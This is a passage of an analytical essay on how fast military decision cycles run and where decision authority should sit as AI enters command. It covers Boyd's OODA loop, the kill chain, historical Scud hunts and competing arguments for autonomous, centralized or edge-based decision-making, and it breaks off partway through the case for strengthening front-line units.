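# Machine-speed decision cycles and where military decision authority should sit

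## The decision cycle, the kill chain and who holds authority

Command and control is the military term for directing forces. A commander sets aims, staff and subordinate units turn them into action, and the reports they send back lead to new orders. Planners in many armed forces believe that the side that completes this cycle faster wins. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given that belief new weight, because software can now sort sensor data, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and attack a target faster than people can. Whether faster decisions win fights is a factual question, but people often treat its answer as also settling the organisational question of whether a senior commander, the officer on the spot or a machine should make the choice to act.

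### The loop and the chain

The most common model of a military decision is the OODA loop, described by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Each side in a fight observes (takes in information), orients (works out what it means in the light of experience), decides and acts, then starts again because the action has changed the situation. Boyd's theory went well beyond these four steps, but they are enough to describe a single decision. Tempo is the rate at which one side completes these cycles relative to its opponent, so a force that halves its decision time gains no tempo if the enemy does the same.

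In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) place decision-support systems mainly in the first three steps. These systems turn raw intelligence into one coherent picture, then generate and rank courses of action, such as which aircraft strike which targets. They treat weapons that act by themselves as a separate category with its own problems.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the loop traces the steps of a single decider and omits the limits of each person's authority and the communication between levels of command. The loop fits a lone fighter pilot well but fits a headquarters badly, because there one officer observes, another orients, and a third, perhaps in another country, decides.

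For attacks, armed forces use a more concrete model, the kill chain. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps. An attack on a truck that carries a ballistic missile illustrates them. The truck's crew drives it out of hiding, stops, raises the missile, fires and drives off.

1. Find. A sensor picks up something that might be a launcher, such as a truck leaving a tunnel or the heat of a launch.
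2. Fix. Operators turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed.
3. Track. They keep it in view. If they lose it, they have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
4. Target. Staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, match an available weapon to the truck and obtain approval to attack.
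5. Engage. The order goes to the operator of the weapon, who attacks.
6. Assess. Analysts check whether the attack destroyed the launcher and whether somebody should strike again.

Finding, fixing and tracking correspond to the loop's observe and orient stages, and targeting to its decide stage. According to the doctrine, targeting can be the longest of the six steps because it must satisfy the most requirements.

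The enemy's crew sets the deadline for all this. According to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026), Iranian crews in the war that began that February could set up and fire in as little as ten minutes at a site they had prepared and trained on. An improvised site on a roadside or in a field could add up to thirty minutes. The missile launches 15 to 20 seconds after the crew presses the button, and the heat then reveals the position to satellites. Even against one enemy, the deadline also varies with the missile's fuel. According to Ynet's *Game-changer partnership*, on the same campaign, a solid-fuel missile can launch within minutes of being raised, whereas a liquid-fuel missile needs several dozen minutes of fuelling in the open.

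The National Research Council's *Thrusts of The Time Critical Strike FNC Program* (2002), a review of US Navy research, contains the condition for success in its simplest form:

identification time + decision time + weapon flight time < dwell time

Dwell time is how long the target stays where the attacker can find and hit it. If a launcher has already been in the open for a while, only the remaining time counts. Suppose that ten minutes remain, that operators need three to confirm the target and that the missile takes four to arrive. The commander then has three minutes to decide. If an armed drone nearby cuts the flight to one minute, the commander has six. The Council described two ways to strike in time: shorten identification and decision, or shorten the flight, with very fast weapons or with weapons that circle near the target area until a commander needs them.

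### Where the clock starts and stops

Armed forces and manufacturers often sum up their progress in one number, the sensor-to-shooter time. The number means little by itself because sources measure it between different points. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) contains three examples. General John Jumper, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, wanted the kill chain down to ten minutes or less, counted from the moment a sensor spots the target to the moment a shooter locks on to it. That count excludes the weapon's flight. In Afghanistan, 19 minutes passed between a ground controller's sighting of Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge and the strike by a B-52 bomber. That figure includes the strike but no search or long approval, because the controller could already see the target plainly and had authority to release weapons against tanks. In the Kosovo war of 1999,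 approval alone took an average of 14 days for fixed targets, with more than a dozen nations voting.

European Security & Defence's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* (2022) defines the kill chain as starting even earlier, when the target appears. If a launcher stands in a field for twenty minutes before any sensor detects it, those twenty minutes count under this definition but not under Jumper's.

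Two accounts of the same campaign can give different times because they measure different parts of the process. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and British forces hunted Iraqi Scud missiles, which crews fired from trucks in the desert. The National Interest's *What the Great Scud Hunt Tells About a War With North Korea* gives at least thirty minutes for relaying a launch report from the command centre in Riyadh to a command aircraft and then to a strike aircraft. The RAND history *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* gives fifty minutes or more, measured from when a ground team identified a target to when the bombs fell. The difference hardly mattered against the Iraqis. US planners had expected a crew to need half an hour to pack up after firing, but according to Time's *Iraq: The Great Scud Hunt* some crews left in as little as six minutes. If a crew had stayed for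 forty minutes, a reader might conclude from the first figure that a strike could arrive in time, and from the second that it could not.

### Command, control and the person in the loop

Command and control are different jobs. Richard and colleagues define command as setting intent and initial conditions, and control as modifying conditions while the situation develops. A general exercises command by ranking launchers above bridges and ruling out any strike near a hospital, while an officer who diverts a drone to a truck that has just left a tunnel is exercising control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that draws the line slightly differently. Under that doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also decides and leads, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations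 do. On that reading, an officer can pass control of a weapon to a subordinate, or to software, and still be accountable for the result.

Under centralized command a senior headquarters chooses the action, while under decentralized command the unit or machine in contact with the enemy does. Hepworth and colleagues define the difference by who holds decision rights, and note that real forces nearly always mix the two. Many Western forces profess mission command, in which the leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome and leaves the method to subordinates. Pre-delegation is more specific, in that a commander authorizes people or machines in advance to fire under stated conditions. US Air Force doctrine permits a version in which the operations centre passes authority to aircrews along with criteria they must meet before releasing a weapon.

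Three related terms describe the human role in a single attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagement. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, classes a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This covers supervised as well as unsupervised systems, since the operator need not act in either case.

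The labels "human in the loop" and "human out of the loop" are ambiguous unless they refer to a specific step, because a kill chain has several points at which a person might approve something. Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002), in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, proposed a way to catch a launcher just after it fires. An infrared satellite would register the launch, and a controller would authorise an aircraft to fire a hypersonic weapon at the rough position. Near that position, the weapon would release four small autonomous weapons to search the area and destroy whatever launcher they found. The controller would therefore approve the shot without approving the particular launcher to be destroyed.

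### Four places for the same decision

As the inequality above shows, how fast a decision must be depends on the target, the sensors and the weapon. Who makes the decision is a separate question, and there are four main candidates.

| Where authority sits | Who makes the choice | What the choice has to wait for | What the decider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior commander with staff | The commander, on staff advice | Reports up, staff checks, orders down | The whole theatre, as of the last reports |
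| Senior commander with AI | The commander, from options that software has ranked | Reports up, the commander's own checking, orders down | The whole theatre, as the software has filtered it |
| Human unit commander | The officer, pilot or team leader in contact | That person's own observation and judgement | The local scene, plus earlier orders |
| Autonomous system | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | Sensing and computation | Whatever its sensors and data links supply |

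The row with AI is the newest in practice. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", in which, according to Richard and colleagues, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Such software can shorten staff work, but reports still take time to arrive and the commander still needs time to read. The software can also shift authority without anyone ordering it. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that picks which sources to consult has in effect acquired decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason with. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, also tends to shift authority to the software. A general who approves every top-ranked option within seconds is formally in the table's second row but in practice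 close to its fourth.

A tight deadline does not by itself determine who should decide. An officer in a distant operations centre who is watching live video from an armed drone may decide within a minute, while a team leader on the ground with a poor radio and no suitable weapon may need an hour to have any effect. A senior headquarters can also save time without giving up authority. US Air Force doctrine recommends, for example, that staff work on several steps in parallel, keep aircraft on call, and settle priorities and guidance before any target appears.

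The rows do differ in their drawbacks. Reporting upward takes time, as the Scud hunt showed. British special forces teams in western Iraq sent each sighting to the air control centre in Riyadh, which relayed it through an airborne control aircraft to the bombers. Frustrated by the delay, the teams began attacking vehicles themselves with the Milan missiles they carried. According to the doctrine, a crew whose aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon may likewise be able to go from finding a target to attacking it without a lengthy approval process.

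Local decision-makers see less of the war than a higher headquarters does. A patrol in the desert could see a Scud as an inaccurate missile on a truck, but Washington saw a threat to the alliance. The missiles drew so much effort because Israeli retaliation might have driven the Arab members out of the coalition. A higher headquarters can send such a priority down as a standing order, but the patrol could not have worked it out alone. In the 2026 war, the Irish Times reported signs that Israel and the United States had collapsed some entrances to Iran's underground missile bases and were trying to channel crews through the few they left open, which they could watch. Deciding which entrances to leave open requires a view of all the tunnels. That decision is made slowly, and it gives the drone operators below more time for their fast ones.

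The US Air Force's rule is that authority to engage should go to the part of the command system with the best information and direct communications to the weapon's operator, with certain sensitive targets reserved for levels above the theatre commander. Speed is not the criterion, though using it would often put authority at the same level. Richard and colleagues likewise list the quality and timeliness of decisions as separate measures of command and control, and a force can improve one at the expense of the other.

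### What would count as evidence

Tempo is relative, so a claim that faster cycles win must be based on both sides' times. The coalition improved its procedures in 1991, for example by placing British liaison officers in Riyadh. But the Iraqis had already cut the time they took to set up and launch a Scud from as long as 90 minutes, which was usual for Soviet crews, to under half an hour, without their enemies knowing.

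The result also has to be something outside the cycle. A count of strikes or of minutes saved shows that a force did more or acted sooner, and such counts can be badly wrong. Coalition aircraft reportedly struck about 100 mobile launchers in 1991. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* cites the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official study, for the later finding that most and possibly all of these were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors. The Iranian case is harder to interpret. Ballistic missile launches at the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven within a week, and Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. In May 2026, *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2026), relayed a Washington Post report of a CIA assessment that Iran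 still had roughly 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. Launches could have fallen while most launchers survived, since crews who expect to die within minutes of leaving a tunnel may fire less. In that case, whether the campaign worked depends on whether its purpose was to stop the firing or to destroy the launchers, and a fair test would define that purpose beforehand.

It is harder to establish what caused the outcome. Iran's air defences had failed, so drones could wait over the tunnel mouths and strikes could follow almost at once. Control of the sky made that speed possible, so quick decisions alone cannot explain the outcome. In 1991 the obstacle was finding and targeting mobile launchers. Aircrews saw them on 42 occasions but could aim well enough to release weapons on only eight. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, in an extract reproduced by PBS Frontline, put the chance of finding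 a launcher as extremely low even when crews had the launch point in near real time, because of the limits of the aircraft's sensors. Instant approval of every strike by headquarters would therefore have changed little.

The most convincing evidence about speed would therefore come from repeated trials that vary only the decision time, keep the forces, sensors and weapons the same, and count attacks on the wrong truck as well as hits on the right one. Evidence about authority would have to come from trials that change who decides while keeping the information the same. If an autonomous weapon attacks the launcher sooner than a headquarters does, but the weapon was overhead and the headquarters was working from a report half an hour old, the trial has compared two sets of sensors and communications and does not show who should decide.

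## What Boyd argued about tempo and command

The idea that the faster side wins owes much to Boyd, who never set it out in a book. He explained it in hours-long briefings and kept changing the slides. After his death, Air University Press published the most widely copied set, from August 1987, as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). A transcript of his talks to Marine officers, Boyd's *Discourse on Winning and Losing* (1989), includes some of the argument missing from the slides. In both, Boyd said more about confusion than about speed, and he had a fairly definite view of which level of command should decide what.

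### Fighters and fast transients

Boyd was a fighter pilot and instructor first. In the 1960s he and Tom Christie, a civilian mathematician, developed energy-maneuverability theory, a way of comparing fighters by the energy they can gain or lose. An aircraft has potential energy from its height and kinetic energy from its speed, and the pilot can trade one for the other. Dividing the total by the aircraft's weight gives a figure in metres:

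energy height = altitude + speed² / 2g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A jet at 9,000 metres and 250 metres per second has an energy height of about 12,200 metres. The rate at which a pilot can add to it depends on the engine and the drag of the air:

rate of gain = speed × (thrust − drag) / weight

Boyd compared American and Soviet fighters in this way across speeds, altitudes and turning loads. According to Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, Boyd found every Soviet fighter more manoeuvrable than its American counterpart.

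Pilots and designers generally concluded that a pilot should save or gain energy. Flight tests of two prototype fighters in the 1970s, the YF-16 and the YF-17, changed Boyd's mind. He had several teams with computer simulations of air combat predict the better aircraft before seeing the flight data. Their predictions were right in some areas and wrong in others. The programs left out how quickly a pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to another. In the tests, pilots sometimes deliberately gave up energy. A pilot who brakes from 250 to 150 metres per second at a constant height loses about 2,000 metres of energy height, but a pursuer who cannot brake as quickly flies past him and becomes the target. Boyd called these quick switches fast transients, and suspected that they would work against any opponent who has to keep up, in the air or elsewhere.

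In his review essay *Opportunity Lost* (2021), Ian Brown, a Marine officer who has written a book on Boyd, reproduces a note in Boyd's handwriting. In it, Boyd traces the OODA loop to the prototype tests, whereas many accounts trace it to his flying in the Korean War. Boyd applied the loop to Korea afterwards, to explain why the American F-86 Sabre did well against the MiG-15.

### How a picture of the world goes stale

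Boyd's 1976 essay "Destruction and Creation" is about the mental pictures people act on. He argued that people want above all to keep their capacity for independent action, so they need concepts that match reality and must change them when reality changes. They do this by breaking existing concepts into parts (analysis) and joining parts from different concepts into something new (synthesis). In a later briefing he illustrated this by asking his audience to imagine a skier, a motorboat, a bicycle and a toy tank, and then to keep only the skis, outboard motor, handlebars and rubber treads, which together make a snowmobile.

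Boyd argued that a concept decays when people only refine it from within. They use the concept to choose what to observe, then adjust it to fit what they observed, and may never see evidence that would contradict it. Boyd supported this with Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. None of these establishes his claim. Gödel's theorem concerns formal proofs, and the second law forbids a fall in entropy only in isolated systems, which armies are not. Boyd's version of Heisenberg's formula sets the minimum product of the uncertainties in position and velocity at Planck's constant divided by mass. For a ten-tonne aircraft, that is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸ square metres per second, far too small to affect anyone's observations.

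Boyd's everyday argument holds without the physics. During the 1991 Scud hunt, coalition aircrews bombed decoys and other vehicles, and each apparent hit would have confirmed their idea of what a launcher looked like.

### Getting inside the loop

In "Patterns of Conflict", the longest of the briefings, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, getting inside the enemy's loop. In an invented case that shows the difference, an armoured column is advancing on a river, and the defending headquarters needs thirty minutes to get a reserve force moving after a scout's report. The column's commander can change direction every twenty minutes.

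1. At noon scouts report that the column is heading for the northern bridge, and the headquarters concludes that the bridge is the objective.
2. At 12:20 the column turns towards a ford in the south.
3. At 12:30 the reserve sets off for the bridge, under an order that made sense at noon.
4. Scouts now report tanks near the ford. Perhaps the move north was a feint, perhaps there are two columns, or perhaps one group of scouts is wrong. Sorting this out takes the staff forty-five minutes instead of thirty.
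5. At 12:40 the column turns again. By the time the reserve has a new order, events have overtaken that one as well. Some of the defending commanders start waiting for a third, and others act on their own.

The delay at the fourth step separates Boyd's theory from a plain race. If the headquarters had kept needing thirty minutes, it would have stayed late by roughly the same amount, and a strong reserve might still have won. Boyd claimed that the lag grows because each mismatch between what people expect and what they meet makes it harder to form the next picture of the situation, and the fear of dying makes it harder still. He told the Marines to think of an officer already working at four-fifths of his capacity whose boss gives him a second task, and then a third. Eventually, the enemy's units mostly still exist but no longer act together.

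Raw speed is only one way to bring this about. When a member of the Quantico audience asked whether one had to act first, Boyd said no, because tempo is relative and slowing the opponent down would do. He thought the guerrillas in Vietnam had moved slowly and still operated at a faster tempo than the Americans, who were disoriented. Deception and irregularity directly distort the opponent's picture of the situation. If the column had driven straight at the bridge at twice the speed, the defenders would have had less time to react but would have been right about where it was going.

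Rapid change can also confuse the side that attempts it. A column that turns every twenty minutes may lose its own fuel trucks. Boyd wrote that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos. He named the difficulty of keeping an attack coordinated through repeated shifts as a weakness of the German blitzkrieg.

### Orientation and the 1995 drawing

Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" throughout the 1987 slides, but he sketched the loop himself only in 1995, two years before he died. Hammond says that Boyd never drew the familiar diagram, a circle of four arrows. In Boyd's sketch, observation takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances and feeds them forward to orientation. Orientation is a cluster of five things that affect one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of analysis and synthesis. It feeds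 forward to decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis", and decision feeds forward to action, which he labelled "test". Feedback returns to observation.

Two more arrows leave orientation, both marked "implicit guidance and control". One runs back to observation and the other runs straight to action, bypassing decision. Boyd did not define the label on the sketch, but the arrows and his earlier briefings make its meaning fairly clear. Experience guides what a sergeant observes when, after months around decoy launchers, he looks first at the ground behind a suspicious truck because a heavy vehicle should have left deep tracks. It also guides his action when he hears an incoming shell and drops before considering any alternatives. He makes a deliberate decision only when the situation is unfamiliar or the options are close.

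Orientation matters most in this version because it affects every other step. Boyd had already written in "Organic Design for Command and Control", a briefing in the 1987 set, that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act. Two headquarters with identical sensors and delays can therefore interpret the same battle differently. Boyd cited the French in 1940 as a side slowed by its ideas. He blamed the fortifications of the Maginot Line less than the mentality that went with them.

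In Boyd's late version of the loop, much of the gain in speed comes from skipping a stage, which people can do safely only if their orientation is good. Training and varied experience therefore matter more than quicker staff work. The popular advice to go round the loop faster instead treats decision-making as four stages, each of which staff or software can shorten. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, complains in his foreword to Brown's *A New Conception of War* (2018) that others reduced Boyd's ideas to the loop. The Marine Corps had drawn on Boyd, along with Clausewitz and Sun Tzu, for its main doctrinal manual, yet Van Riper found only a handful of officers who knew more about Boyd's ideas than the four steps.

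Boyd is partly to blame for the popular reading of the loop, which exaggerates a point he did make about tempo. The slide that introduces the loop in "Patterns of Conflict" begins with faster tempo, and he twice quoted a German general, Günther Blumentritt, on the principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage".

### Who should decide

Boyd argued that every level of command, from platoon to theatre, has its own decision loop, and that the loop lengthens towards the top because higher commanders have more events to consider. If a corps headquarters approves each platoon's moves, the platoons have to fight at the pace of the corps. Boyd therefore wanted each level to run at its natural rhythm, with the fast, small loops working inside the slow, large one.

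When an army runs hundreds of fast decision loops at once, its units can stop working together. Boyd borrowed German solutions to this problem. Officers need a common outlook, which Blumentritt attributed to long years of identical training. Boyd also treated mission command as a contract between commander and subordinate, under which the subordinate may object if the task is impossible or the resources too small. This contract does not coordinate neighbouring units, so the commander also names a *Schwerpunkt*, the focus of main effort, which everyone else supports without waiting for instructions.

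Suppose a company commander whose battalion is the main effort finds an unguarded crossing two kilometres from the one in the plan. Under detailed control he would report it and wait, but under Boyd's arrangement he crosses, because he knows the division has to be over the river by nightfall. The artillery shifts its fire to help him, and hardly any orders are needed. Boyd thought the secret of the German system was how much its members could leave unsaid, which saved time and gave the enemy less to intercept.

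Boyd's summary slide on command recommends decentralizing tactically, so that lower commanders can exploit opportunities as they appear, and centralizing strategically. The centre sets aims, matches ambitions to means, allocates resources and shapes the focus of the whole effort. Under this division, the decision to hunt Scuds in 1991 would be made at the top, while the patrol or aircrew would choose which truck to attack.

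Boyd was scathing about attempts to fix command with equipment. After troubled exercises in the late 1970s and the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, he saw the Pentagon respond by seeking more sensors, computers and fusion centres, all tied into one giant system. But he did not expect senior officers to just wait for reports, and he admired General Yeshayahu Gavish, who in the war of June 1967 visited his brigades, listened in on their radio networks and sent staff officers to follow two divisions in half-tracks. This once allowed Gavish to correct a false impression of the battle at a subordinate's headquarters. Such monitoring need not mean taking over a subordinate's decisions, and Boyd wrote that it should not interfere.

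Boyd's reasons for delegating do not settle whether software could replace the company commander. One reason was a short decision loop, and a machine's loop is very short. The idea of hyperwar, a war with almost no human decisions in the loop, rests mainly on this reason. His other reason was that the subordinate shares the commander's outlook and can object to a bad mission. He based this on people who had trained together for years, and he liked to tell audiences that people, not machines, fight wars.

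### Does the theory hold up?

In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), the Australian author Stephen Robinson criticizes Boyd's use of history. According to Brown's hostile review, Robinson argues that Boyd relied on German generals who had polished their record after 1945, and on Basil Liddell Hart, a British theorist who claimed credit for blitzkrieg. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his associates questioned two of the generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted much of what the group believed. Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring their answers and misleading later audiences.

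Brown replies that Robinson judged the theory by a 1978 version of "Patterns of Conflict", although the archive holds 33 versions, several of them later than the conferences. Boyd called Liddell Hart's book garbage, and in the 1989 talks he mentioned Liddell Hart six times, compared with 37 mentions of Sun Tzu and 46 of Clausewitz. This evidence largely refutes the claim that the theory rests on Liddell Hart, and Brown is right that deliberate deception needs better proof. His defence is weaker on the generals, because Robinson's failure to check the later versions does not show that Boyd corrected them. In the 1987 slides Boyd still took his account of the common outlook from Blumentritt and claimed that the Germans had repeatedly operated inside their enemies' loops. Brown himself grants that the conference exchanges raise valid questions.

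Boyd's theory could be right despite the bad history, but military history was his main evidence, and without it much of the theory is a hypothesis that needs to be tested another way. His defenders point to the theory's wider foundations. Brown regards Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2005) as the most detailed account of how Boyd's thought developed, through Sun Tzu, Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific change, chaos theory and complex adaptive systems. The book presents Boyd as a theorist of adaptation, with speed as one part of his theory. This reading represents his slides more fairly than the four-arrow circle does, but such a broad theory is also harder to prove wrong.

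If a slow side wins, as the guerrillas did in Vietnam, and the analyst then says that its effective tempo was higher, no result can count against the theory. Boyd's classification of wars also allows an analyst to attribute such a win to attrition, which relies on firepower. He put the Allies of the Second World War mostly in that category, and they won, so getting inside the enemy's loop cannot be necessary for victory. Blitzkrieg is not sufficient either, since Boyd himself counted twelve successes and five failures among blitzkrieg campaigns.

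A fair test of Boyd's theory would measure both sides' decision loops before anyone knew the outcome. Observers would record how long each side took to change its orders after an event, how often events made those orders obsolete, and how closely each headquarters' map matched the ground. If Boyd was right, the confused side's delays would grow, and its units would stop cooperating before it had lost most of its strength. If the delays stayed constant, or if cooperation broke down only after heavy losses, firepower would be the better explanation.

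Boyd's loop is also harder to apply to armies than to pilots. A pilot has one mind, sees the result of a turn within seconds and may die of a single mistake, whereas an army can be confused in one sector and well informed in another, and can give up ground while it recovers. Boyd gave each level of command its own loop, so the objection that the loop describes a lone decider applies more to the four-arrow version than to his. But he did not show that success in many small loops adds up to success in the large one. By his own account, the German infiltration attacks of 1918 succeeded at once for platoons, companies and battalions, then failed for corps and armies. The assault teams were exhausted, supplies could not keep up, and General Ludendorff used his reserves to reinforce attacks that had stalled.

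Speed has some value even without the psychological effects Boyd described, because a strike has to land within the target's dwell time. A force can hit a launcher in time even if the launcher's crew understands the situation perfectly. Speed can also help a force that has poor information, if it learns from each attempt, because more attempts allow more corrections. But if the feedback is also false, as when a burning decoy looks like a burning launcher, a force with a faster loop only uses more weapons before anyone notices the error.

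## Three answers to where authority should sit at machine speed

Boyd's case for trusting subordinates applies only partly to software, and writers on military AI disagree about who should hold authority. Some want to give machines the authority to act, others want to give it to a senior commander using AI, and others want AI to strengthen the human units in contact with the enemy.

Proponents of the three answers often have different decisions in mind. A tactical decision concerns one engagement, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile. An operational decision arranges many engagements over days or weeks, such as which air defences to destroy first and with which aircraft. A strategic decision concerns the war as a whole, including whether to start, widen or end it. An argument that holds for tactical decisions may not hold for operational ones.

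General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, has endorsed speed without choosing among these positions. MeriTalk reported his speech of 16 September 2026, in which he said advantage would go to the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first. In one of his examples, the rescuers of two soldiers whose Apache helicopter had crashed near Oman in June used AI to turn data from thousands of miles of sea into one clear picture. That example favours a headquarters that sees everything. In the other, Ukrainian drones use computer vision to keep flying at a target after jamming cuts their link, which favours a machine acting alone.

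### Passing authority to machines

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, redefined an older word, "hyperwar", in a 2017 article. Their definition, which Force India reprinted, is conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes almost no time. They also stressed that machines can act in many places at once. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain concluded that a small force under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at the critical points.

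1. The side with the faster decision cycle wins.
2. Software can observe, orient, decide and act faster than people, and can do so in thousands of places at once.
3. If a person has to approve each action, the cycle slows to that person's pace.
4. An enemy who removes the person will have the faster cycle.

Therefore machines must choose the individual actions, and people should confine themselves to saying what they want to achieve.

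Husain left people more authority than the word "hyperwar" suggests. In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, he said that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that a person might have to approve each shot for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He also warned that reducing human control too far, too soon, would put transparency and safety at risk.

A year earlier, in March 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College had described a similar idea in China. He wrote that AI would speed up combat until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain could no longer cope and people would have to hand most decisions to machines. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) quotes the passage in English, crediting it to China's defence ministry in the text but to Chen in the footnote. Chen still expected people to stay on the loop, mostly watching and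 occasionally intervening.

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, traced much of the Chinese military's early thinking about AI to the Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The result led to seminars at high levels of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Chen's article came out three days after the match ended. The match was weak evidence about war, since both Go players see the whole board and neither can put a fake stone on it. Kania also found no agreed theory of AI in the PLA, only the views of particular officers and academics.

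Later Chinese writing is more hesitant. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in the PLA's official newspaper, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu wrote that if commanders do not give such machines the authority to fire, the machines will deter much less, but if commanders do, machines will decide who lives. They concluded that AI must stay under human control.

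The military historian James Lacey makes the most extreme claim. In *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he argues that after 2030 AI will entirely control operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any armed force that keeps people in or even on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on AGI, which he expects by 2035 even after allowing for over-optimistic forecasts, and he assumes that the systems stay aligned with the goals people intended. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, also expects pressure for speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but he said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 that the shift would take decades.

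Lacey's claim about supervisors does not follow from the argument about speed. A supervisor on the loop delays the system only if it pauses to allow a veto. An enemy gains little by removing a supervisor who causes no delay, unless that supervisor often stops the system by mistake.

The weakest premise is that software can do all four steps, because orientation takes more than speed. Husain illustrated his case with a grid laid over the battlefield. In each square, software calculates the ratio of the two sides' strength, then looks for the smallest movement of its own forces that does the most damage. Husain is right that no human commander could follow thousands of these ratios as they change, but they are only as accurate as the software's information about each square. For example, the software might count six friendly drones against two launchers in one square and nothing in the next.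 If both launchers are decoys and three real ones are hidden in the second square, faster calculation only sends the drones to the wrong place sooner. Husain suggested that the software could improve by playing this game against itself millions of times, but that would not reveal that the launchers were fake.

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* defends a narrower version, which leaves planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people and allows autonomy only where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. This version is much easier to accept because defending a ship from a missile seconds away, unlike planning a campaign, is a tactical choice in which the target is fairly easy to describe in advance and a slow decision is as bad as a wrong one.

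### One commander with the whole picture

In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024), two people who mostly favour delegation explained the case for centralization well. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, called the argument for an all-powerful theatre commander perfectly coherent. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said that someone at a higher level has to coordinate attacks because missiles and cyber attacks can now converge on one target from thousands of miles apart.

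1. The most effective attacks combine weapons that belong to distant units.
2. Each unit sees only its own area, so units that arrange such an attack among themselves lose time exchanging information and settling rival claims on the same weapons.
3. AI can merge all their reports into one picture and turn it into ranked courses of action while the picture is still current.
4. Reports reach the headquarters, and orders reach the units, in time.

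Therefore the senior commander should choose the action.

This has some historical support. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed mission command in the nineteenth century mainly because armies had spread out too far and moved too fast for one person to direct. If communications and analysis become fast enough to keep up with the fighting, one of the original reasons for delegating disappears. The article also quotes a 1996 prediction that mission command would die with the last company commander who lacked digital equipment.

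Parts of the PLA lean this way. Its Joint Staff Department called for AI in operational command, planning and decision support. Kania found officers studying Deep Green, an American research programme of the 2000s that was meant to generate options for a commander and predict their results. Kevin Pollpeter, a researcher at the American institute CNA, told Breaking Defense that in many PLA writings AI would act as a chief of staff, producing options from which the commander chooses. Other PLA writings argue for pushing authority down to the lowest levels, and outsiders cannot easily tell which view the leadership holds.

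The PLA also has reasons other than speed for centralizing. It belongs to the Communist Party, whose political commissars have reportedly grown stronger under Xi Jinping. The PLA has also officially criticized its own junior officers for coping badly with uncertainty. A general who distrusts subordinates will want to make their decisions whether or not this saves time, and AI lets that general make more of them.

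The case for centralization depends most on reports and orders getting through. The Chinese doctrine of "system destruction warfare" aims to break these connections. Dean Cheng of the US Institute of Peace pointed out that an attacker can ruin a link without cutting it, because commanders will stop trusting their messages if the attacker alters every third one. Even a headquarters buried in rock has to communicate with ships and aircraft in the open. Centralization therefore works best against an enemy too weak to jam, hack or strike back, and a force that gets used to it in such wars may rely on it in a harder one.

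Human attention is another limit, and better links would not remove it. If a theatre has 500 possible targets a day and the commander spends three minutes on each, the work takes 25 hours a day. The commander would have to delegate most of the choices to staff or approve the software's list almost unread. The argument is therefore much stronger for operational decisions, which may number only a handful a day, than for tactical ones.

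### Strengthening the units in contact

Kott and Kaushal prefer to use AI at the "edge", the military term for the units nearest the enemy. Kott said that large command posts survive only minutes on the front in Ukraine, and Kaushal considers the big American air operations centres fragile for similar reasons.

1. A capable enemy will jam, hack or destroy the headquarters and links on which central command depends.
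2. Even when the links work, the central picture is partly out of date, and the enemy can plant false reports in it.
3. Portable computers can now give a small unit analysis that used to require a large staff.
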